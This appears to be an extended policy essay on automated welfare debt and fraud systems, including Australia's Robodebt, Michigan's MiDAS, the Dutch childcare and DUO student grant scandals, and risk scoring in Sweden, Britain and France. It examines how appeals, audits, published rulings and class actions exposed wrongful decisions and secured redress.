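Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services found roughly 300,000 mismatches a year between its own records and tax data. Staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious and could ask employers for details. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), explained that the department planned about 783,000 reviews under Robodebt for 2016–17. It could carry out so many because it stopped asking employers and left people to disprove the debt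 themselves. Some needed payslips from six or seven years earlier, although the tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two.

### Letters that left out the averaging

In its early letters, the department asked people to "confirm" their income. Glenn found that the letters didn't clearly explain how using the tax figures could increase a debt, and left out the specialist helpline's number. One complainant, Mr S, had worked irregular shifts as a security guard and said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed the yearly figure because it was correct, and received a bill for $3,777.43. After he asked for a reassessment and gave more detail about his earnings, the department reduced the debt to zero.

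Checking the recorded facts would have saved Aisha, but it led Mr S into the mistake because he didn't know what the department would do with the figure. Glenn recommended that the letters explain averaging. The next Ombudsman, Manthorpe (2019), found in *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* that they still didn't explain it adequately in November 2018, by which time the department had sent more than a million letters.

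The department had spent a year testing new wording. Its draft leaflet gave the example of Susan, who earned $3,300 over three fortnights. She would have to repay $1,015 if the department averaged her income and $995 if she supplied the real figures. Anyone reading this would think that finding old payslips would save them about $20. Yet reassessment had cut the debts of five people in Glenn's report from a combined $16,211 to $1,210. Those five were not typical, since they had complained to the Ombudsman, but the leaflet still gave a poor idea of the risk of relying on averaged income.

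Better letters would probably have helped people who still had their payslips, but they wouldn't have made averaging lawful for everyone else. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The Ombudsman's office nevertheless accepted the scheme in 2017 and concentrated on making it clearer and easier to use. An outside reviewer who depends on the department for evidence can miss an error that affects everyone, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

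### Few reviews and hundreds of ignored rulings

Manthorpe reported that the department wrote to 114,653 people with debts to tell them they could ask for a review at any time, even if they had already repaid the money. Only 4,857 got in touch, and 707 asked for a review, about 0.6 percent of the total. The letters went by ordinary post or email, so some never arrived, and the standard text didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many more people would have responded if the letters had included an explanation.

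The department reduced or cancelled 16 percent of debts before May 2017 and 8 percent afterwards. Manthorpe saw the drop as a sign that the department had lowered the risk of demanding too much. Better screening may have contributed, but in 2018 the department also began raising debts against people who hadn't answered its letters. Such people are unlikely to ask for a reduction, so the rate could have halved even if the debts were no more accurate.

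People who took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that a Royal Commission later found that, between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Commission found that the 114 decisions hadn't considered the law that might make averaging unlawful.

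The law professor Terry Carney was one of the tribunal members who ruled against the department. In March 2017 he asked it to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It didn't attend, and it left two of the questions unanswered in its written reply. He held that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department decided it had no grounds to challenge his ruling, but it went on averaging and, in later cases, didn't tell the tribunal about the ruling.

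It could do this because the tribunal heard these cases in private and didn't publish the decisions. If the department had appealed, the case would have gone to the tribunal's second level, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The department also had a financial reason to accept its losses quietly. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 people, or roughly $1,970 each. At that average, losing all 431 cases would have cost it about $850,000, but one published defeat could have endangered the whole $751 million.

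### What stopped Robodebt and what people got back

Deanna Amato learned of her debt in January 2019, when the government took her tax refund of $1,709.87. Carney (2019) reports that the letters about the $2,754 debt, which was for a period of study in 2012, had gone to an old address. She had worked full-time for half the tax year and studied for the other half. She later testified that "it was really obvious that they had averaged out over the whole year". The government recalculated the overpayment as $1.48, according to SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case*.

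Amato could see the mistake without a better explanation, but she needed a lawyer to take it to a court whose ruling the government couldn't keep private. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) reports that the government agreed on November 27 to court orders that her debt was invalid. The government had already begun to retreat. In September the Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of averaging broke the law, and on November 19 an internal email announced that averaging alone would no longer be enough to establish a debt. A law firm started a class action the same day.

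People then got money back in three rounds. The figures come from two Federal Court judgments, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) and *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

| Round | Amount | How people get it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds from July 2020 | About $751 million | The government finds the debts and repays them |
| Settlement approved in 2021 | $112 million, including legal costs | The government works out each share and pays it if it has current bank details |
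| Settlement approved in 2026 | Up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation | People register, then choose a fixed sum or an individual assessment |

The first settlement mainly compensated people for lost interest. Murphy noted that the government had kept using the system despite about 29 tribunal decisions against it by May 2017, but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew it was unlawful.

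The Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. Two class members sought to appeal against the first settlement, and the government agreed to the larger one. Under that settlement, people who had money taken can get $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who want more must document their losses, and the last of them may not be paid until July 2028.

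### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It compared what claimants had reported with information from employers, and it could issue a finding of fraud without anyone examining the case. One of its methods, known as income spreading, divided a person's quarterly earnings evenly among the weeks of the quarter.

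Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims $300 a week in benefits for the remaining seven. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $600 a week, so she seems to have hidden $600 in each week she claimed. If earnings of that size rule out any benefit, the agency demands 7 × $300 = $2,100. Michigan could then add a penalty of four times the overpayment, or $8,400, for a total of $10,500 before interest.

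In the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that the agency sent its questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Recipients had ten days to answer whether they had intentionally provided false information. If they didn't reply, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The claimants also alleged that the notices didn't explain the factual basis for the finding. People who missed the 30-day appeal deadline could then lose wages or tax refunds.

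There seems to be no reliable count of how many people appealed or won. The error rate is much better known, because the state re-examined old cases after claimants and a trade union sued in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated findings that year and agreed to a wider review in a 2017 settlement. The agency found that 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. The error rate may have been lower in the second group because employees caught some of the system's mistakes, though the two groups of cases could also have differed in other ways.

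The state refunded about $21 million, but it didn't automatically compensate people for what happened while it held their money. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* shows how hard that compensation was to obtain. The agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in December 2014 and took his tax refunds the following June. It eventually withdrew the accusation. Bauserman also brought a class action for others in his position.

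The state argued that he had missed a six-month time limit, which it counted from the fraud notice. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the limit ran from the day the state took the money. That meant Bauserman's claim was on time, but another named claimant's was too late because he had lost money more than six months before he acted. In 2022 the court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million that October.

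### Dutch childcare benefits and the all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch tax administration pays working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. From about 2013 it looked for organised fraud and sometimes stopped payments to every parent who used a suspect childcare agency. It also used a risk model to select applications for staff to check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the administration's use of nationality in that model was unlawful and discriminatory.

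The model influenced who came under suspicion, but a legal rule made the consequences ruinous. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent can prove having paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit in line with the proven costs:

10,000 × 11,500 ÷ 12,000 = €9,583

The parent would owe €417. The tax administration instead held that a parent who hadn't paid the full share had no right to any benefit, so the parent owed €10,000.

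Many parents didn't know what they had done wrong. In a 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), the National Ombudsman criticised the administration for stopping the benefits of 232 families without properly checking each case and for leaving the families waiting. Letters requesting proof didn't make clear what was missing. Courts didn't always receive the complete file, and some parents who later obtained theirs found many pages blacked out.

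Reasons and files might have helped these parents, but they couldn't have helped the parent in the example. That parent might understand the decision perfectly, produce every receipt and admit to being €500 short. A judge could accept all of this and still uphold the demand for €10,000, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had approved the all-or-nothing rule. Even a fully independent reviewer with the complete file would have had to follow that ruling.

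On October 23, 2019, the Council of State changed its interpretation and required the tax administration to consider proportionality. Parliament hadn't changed the relevant law in the meantime, so the court could have read it less harshly all along. In a 2021 review of its own role, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

The change in case law came too late for parents who had already lost their cases, and most of the redress came through politics. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Before resigning, it had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, however small the original debt. Tens of thousands applied, and many waited years for a decision on their full losses.

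### How one win can reach other people

Publishing Carney's ruling in 2017 would have taken little more work than removing personal details. Other claimants could have cited it, and journalists could have asked the department why it was still averaging incomes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level social security decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. The tribunal that replaced the old one in 2024 must publish them, but its president decides which conclusions are significant.

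A special panel of the new tribunal can also issue guidance decisions, which most members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou, as head of the tribunal, argued that this and other reforms would probably have forced a decision on Robodebt by March 2017. He acknowledged that a department could still avoid a panel's ruling by offering the claimant a favourable settlement, though the president could alert ministers anyway.

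The Dutch affair showed that binding rulings can spread a harsh interpretation as efficiently as a fair one. The Council of State's strict rulings were public, and lower courts followed them in thousands of cases. A higher court therefore needs a way to learn how its rulings affect people, and lower courts need room to point out results that seem absurd.

Class actions work even if the organisation ignores its individual losses, and they can protect people who never file anything, as the cases in Idaho and Florida did. But they are expensive. In the 2026 Robodebt settlement, up to $60 million is for administration and $13.5 million for lawyers, and $35 million of the compensation goes to a company that helped pay for the litigation. Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the original case if the law firm hadn't agreed to charge only if it won.

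A class action also depends on what lawyers can find out before they settle. The first Robodebt settlement proved far too small after the Royal Commission uncovered more documents. It also bound about 202,000 of the 648,000 class members without paying them anything, mostly because the department had calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements they supplied. Murphy thought their claims would probably have failed at trial, so he approved the settlement but let members who objected leave it.

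A duty to search for similar cases puts the work on the organisation that has the records. Michigan's review shows how much such a search can find, but the state started it only after people had sued. In Australia, the head of the department already had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, but the Royal Commission found that nobody had told the head about the robodebt decisions. A manager of the appeals branch testified that 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is hard to accept, because at 15 minutes each, the decisions would take 3,250 hours to read, which about two full-time employees could do in a year.

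Deciding what should trigger a search is harder. A single loss may depend on one person's evidence, so rechecking thousands of files after every loss would be wasteful. A regulator could require a search whenever a reviewer rejects the method itself, or when the same reason for reversal appears in, say, ten cases within a year. Staff would have to record why each appeal succeeded, and someone outside the department would have to check those records, because officials who want to protect a programme could classify every loss as exceptional.

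Once an organisation knows whom it has wronged, it can simply pay them. The government began its Robodebt refund programme in July 2020, and by the time of the first settlement it had refunded $707.9 million of the roughly $751 million it had taken, about 94 percent. Earlier, when it invited people to ask for a review, 0.6 percent of them did. Some refunds went to people who had been overpaid benefits, because the government gave up the whole of any debt based even partly on averaging. This made the programme more expensive, but it meant the government did not have to recalculate each person's income from years before.

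Automatic repayment works best for money the organisation has recorded taking. Those records don't show whether a debt notice made someone ill or led them to lose their home, which is why the later Robodebt settlement offers individual assessments. The Dutch government tried to avoid assessing each family's losses by paying a flat €30,000, but it still asked parents to apply and then had to decide who qualified. The sum was more than some families had lost, but it didn't cover the debts others had taken on to repay the tax administration.

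## What public audits find that individual appeals miss

Before an organisation can repair a batch of wrong decisions, someone has to look at many cases together. Auditors can do this without waiting for a complaint, so they can check decisions that nobody challenged, as the US health inspectors did with Medicare Advantage denials. They can also compare how a system treats different groups and check whether it works as the law requires.

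What an audit finds depends on what it samples. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) covers estimated fraud and error in £311.2 billion of benefit spending, whether or not anyone complained. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the benefits department, DWP, overpaid an estimated 3.3 percent the year before. These figures cover only money the department paid out, so they leave out people whose claims it wrongly refused.

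### A disparity that no single explanation reveals

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it looked for false claims by giving each student a risk score based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Employees reviewed the resulting list and chose whom to visit at home. If DUO concluded that a student didn't live at the registered address, it reclaimed the extra money and could add a fine.

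The national statistics office gave Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that tests algorithms for bias, group-level figures on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. The table shows invented counts for 10,000 students, based on the ratios in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing bias").

| | Dutch origin | Non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
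| Students with the grant | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Rated high risk | 800 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| Selected for a home visit | 80 (1%) | 124 (6.2%) |
| Visited, but no misuse found | 40 (0.5%) | 30 (1.5%) |
| Objected to DUO's decision | 8 | 36 |
| Won the objection | 2 (25%) | 9 (25%) |

DUO could truthfully have told one of the 124 students, "We selected you because you are 19, on a vocational course and registered two kilometres from your parents." A Dutch student with the same details could have received the same letter. The risk model had no field for migration background, so a counterfactual explanation would have shown that changing it made no difference. The disparity arose because students with a non-European background were more likely to be on lower-level vocational courses and to live near their parents. A student would have needed everyone else's results to see it.

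The disparity alone doesn't prove that the criteria were unjustified, because they might have predicted misuse. DUO's visits to random samples of students in 2014 and 2017 made it possible to check. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter to parliament, reports that age and education level didn't predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. The random samples were too small to show whether misuse was more common in one group than another.

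The employees who chose whom to visit made the disparity worse. Among students rated high risk, they selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were biased, and suggested that work instructions, such as one to skip student houses, could have contributed. A letter telling students that a person had reviewed the computer's choice would have been accurate but falsely reassuring.

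In each year studied, between 79 and 85 percent of the students who objected to DUO's decisions had a non-European background, which was a warning sign. Success rates alone would have made the system look fair, because DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's background.

### Cancelled payments with no legal basis

Australians on unemployment payments must apply for jobs and attend appointments. If they repeatedly fail to do so without a reasonable excuse, the government can cancel their payment, and they must then wait four weeks and reapply. Until April 2022, the law said the government *must* cancel the payment at the last stage of this process. Parliament changed this to *may*, so an official had to consider whether cancelling was appropriate. Cancelling might be inappropriate if, for example, someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

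According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), nobody changed the software that cancelled a person's payment as soon as an official recorded that they had no reasonable excuse. By July 2024, it had unlawfully cancelled payments to 964 people.

Officials explained the decision by phone and then sent a letter. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the standard letter gave the lack of a reasonable excuse as the reason, but not why the official had rejected the person's excuse. The right to a review was in small print at the end. The Ombudsman's staff watched recordings of four of the officials' investigations, and in one the official didn't offer a review.

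A fuller account of the excuse would have helped people whose excuse was good, but it wouldn't have revealed the legal fault, which was that nobody had decided whether to cancel. A letter that had to give reasons for each step the law required might have revealed it, because the official would have had no reasons to give for that decision.

No appeal seems to have exposed the fault. The agencies' quality checks missed it too, because staff assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising on another matter. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations, and didn't tell the Ombudsman until late 2024. The Ombudsman explained the failure and pressed for repairs, but didn't discover it.

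The investigation found patterns that no job seeker could have seen. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46 percent of those unlawfully cut off but 16 percent of the people using the service, so they were about four and a half times as likely as others to lose their payment this way. After talking to the job seekers, officials also rejected 27 percent of the 18,170 serious failures that outsourced job agencies had reported. Job seekers didn't have to file anything to get this check, so the figure avoids one of the main problems with overturn rates on appeal.

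By December 2025, 604 people had received about $873,000, an average of roughly $1,445 each. The department (DEWR) paid only people it thought would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. Others had to supply evidence of events up to three years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach unfair, partly because the department's first letter didn't say when or why the unlawful cancellation had happened. In October 2026 the department announced on its progress page, *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework*, that it would invite people to claim under a scheme that also covers non-financial losses.

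The Ombudsman's count of 964 covers cancellations under one section of the law. The Ombudsman knew of concerns about a second section but didn't investigate cancellations under it. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, quotes another group's estimate that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. If that estimate is even roughly right, the audit covered a tiny part of the problem.

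### Fraud scores in Sweden and Britain

Agencies often use risk scores only to choose whom to investigate, so the people affected may have no refusal to appeal. Sweden's social insurance agency scored parents who claimed a benefit for looking after sick children. Lighthouse Reports (2024), a group of investigative journalists, found that the agency used the system largely in secret and that the system was more likely to wrongly select people from groups that have historically faced discrimination. The official in charge replied that being investigated was no disadvantage because a human always made the final decision. But the agency delayed payments during investigations, which left some parents without money for basic needs.

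Journalists, rather than a parent's challenge, brought the scores to light. The agency refused their first request for information in 2021, and they kept asking for three years, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the system during the inquiry, Computer Weekly reports. IMY then closed the case, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. No public record seems to show that any parent had a decision reversed or received compensation for a delay.

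In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, reports that the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. An earlier internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. These findings became public because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

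Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 advance requests that the model had flagged, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. An analysis of who gets flagged can't show how many of these rejections were wrong. DWP doesn't appear to have published an independent check of a sample of those rejections, or to have reversed any because of the disparities.

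### Registers and published code

Some governments list their algorithms in public registers. DWP's entry for the advances model in the British register gives the system's name and purpose, the type of model, a contact address and the team responsible. A claimant can learn from the entry that the model exists, but not whether it flagged their request. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch accuses the department of failing to publish required details about its algorithms and says the department went to court to keep information about the model's data risks secret.

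Registers can also be badly incomplete. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that 70 Dutch government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, only 5 percent of which were in the national register.

No published case seems to show anyone using a register entry to get a decision reversed. In one documented use, the entry helped to reassure IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, which examined the advances model and was satisfied with its safeguards. It had considered the department's fairness assessment and also drew assurance from other public bodies' reports. Relying on other bodies' work saves effort, but if the department's own data are misleading, several watchdogs could repeat the same mistake.

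Published code has been more useful to challengers. France's family benefits agency calculates more than 13 million risk scores a month from the data of more than 32 million people, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. The group is part of a coalition of 25 organisations that has asked France's highest administrative court to ban the system. The agency published the code for its newest model, and La Quadrature du Net submitted it to the court as evidence.

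The programs contain a coefficient for each factor. In this type of model, raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives the number by which the factor multiplies the odds of a risky result. For example, a coefficient of 0.7 for unemployment would roughly double the odds, because *e*^0.7 is about 2. This would raise a 10 percent risk (odds of 1 to 9) to about 18 percent (2 to 9). The coalition can therefore argue about exactly how the model treats poor or disabled people without anyone's individual explanation.

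The agency replies that it excluded sensitive variables such as gender and nationality. It also says it targets overpayments because recipients or local offices eventually correct 90 percent of underpayments but only 40 percent of overpayments, according to minutes from Cnaf (2025). A 90 percent correction rate would be remarkably high, but the minutes don't explain how the agency calculated it. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet, and banning the scores wouldn't by itself undo any past decision.

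### Why audits can't replace appeals

Audits are too rare to catch most faults early. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine government algorithms. At nine a year, it would need 48 years to check the 433 AI systems it later counted, although many of those are experiments or minor internal tools. Choosing the riskiest systems to audit would help, but the organisations that use them rate the risk themselves. In the Court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), its vice-president pointed out that these organisations have an incentive to choose "minimal risk" because fewer requirements then apply.

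Many audits also examine an organisation's controls instead of its decisions. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) lists problems including poor control over performance, bias and data leaks. The responsible minister promised to work with the agencies on these problems, but anyone wronged by one of the six algorithms would still have had to find out and complain. Dutch prisoners may be in a similar position. In February 2026, inspectors criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess the risk of reoffending (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The service assesses some 44,000 cases a year this way, and a general finding like this doesn't show which prisoners received the wrong score.

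Auditors often can't force anyone to act on their findings. A Swedish inspectorate criticised the design of the benefit agency's algorithm in 2018, according to Computer Weekly, about seven years before the agency stopped using it. In Australia, the 2022 law that gave officials discretion also required the department to adopt safeguards for automated decisions. In August 2025 the Ombudsman told the department to comply, but the safeguards were still a draft in October 2026.

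An audit can also miss a fault. A Dutch government review had covered DUO's risk model before journalists exposed the problem in 2023. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked why it had taken journalists to find it.

### How audits and appeals helped 10,000 students

The student grant case is also the best-documented example of audits and individual challenges providing evidence for each other. For years, students who went to court won only limited changes. Judges sometimes found that a home visit had gone wrong, and DUO adjusted its guidelines for visits, but these cases didn't expose the discrimination in how DUO chose whom to visit.

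Together, though, the objections gave journalists a lead, because so many of the objectors had a migration background. After the journalists published their findings in June 2023, the education minister stopped the selection process and commissioned the accounting firm PwC to investigate. In March 2024 the minister acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised.

The findings gave students a new argument. On October 29, 2024, a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO couldn't use evidence from a home visit because DUO had selected the student through a discriminatory process. DUO had no other evidence, so the court overturned its decision without the student needing to prove where they had lived.

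About 80 other cases were still open, and 23 people had asked DUO to reopen closed ones. The minister expected these people to win too, and decided not to make everyone else go to court. In November 2024, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science announced that DUO would cancel every fine and repayment demand resulting from the selection process since 2012. This covered about 10,000 students, including those who had never objected, and would cost more than €47 million, plus administrative costs. DUO began repayments in September 2025, according to a later letter from the ministry.

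Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, as the minister admitted. DUO can't identify them, because it can't use the evidence from the visits and can no longer establish where people lived years ago. After stopping the old process in 2023, it switched to checking students at random. Random checks may catch fewer cheats per visit than a good risk model would, but they let DUO measure how common cheating is in each group.
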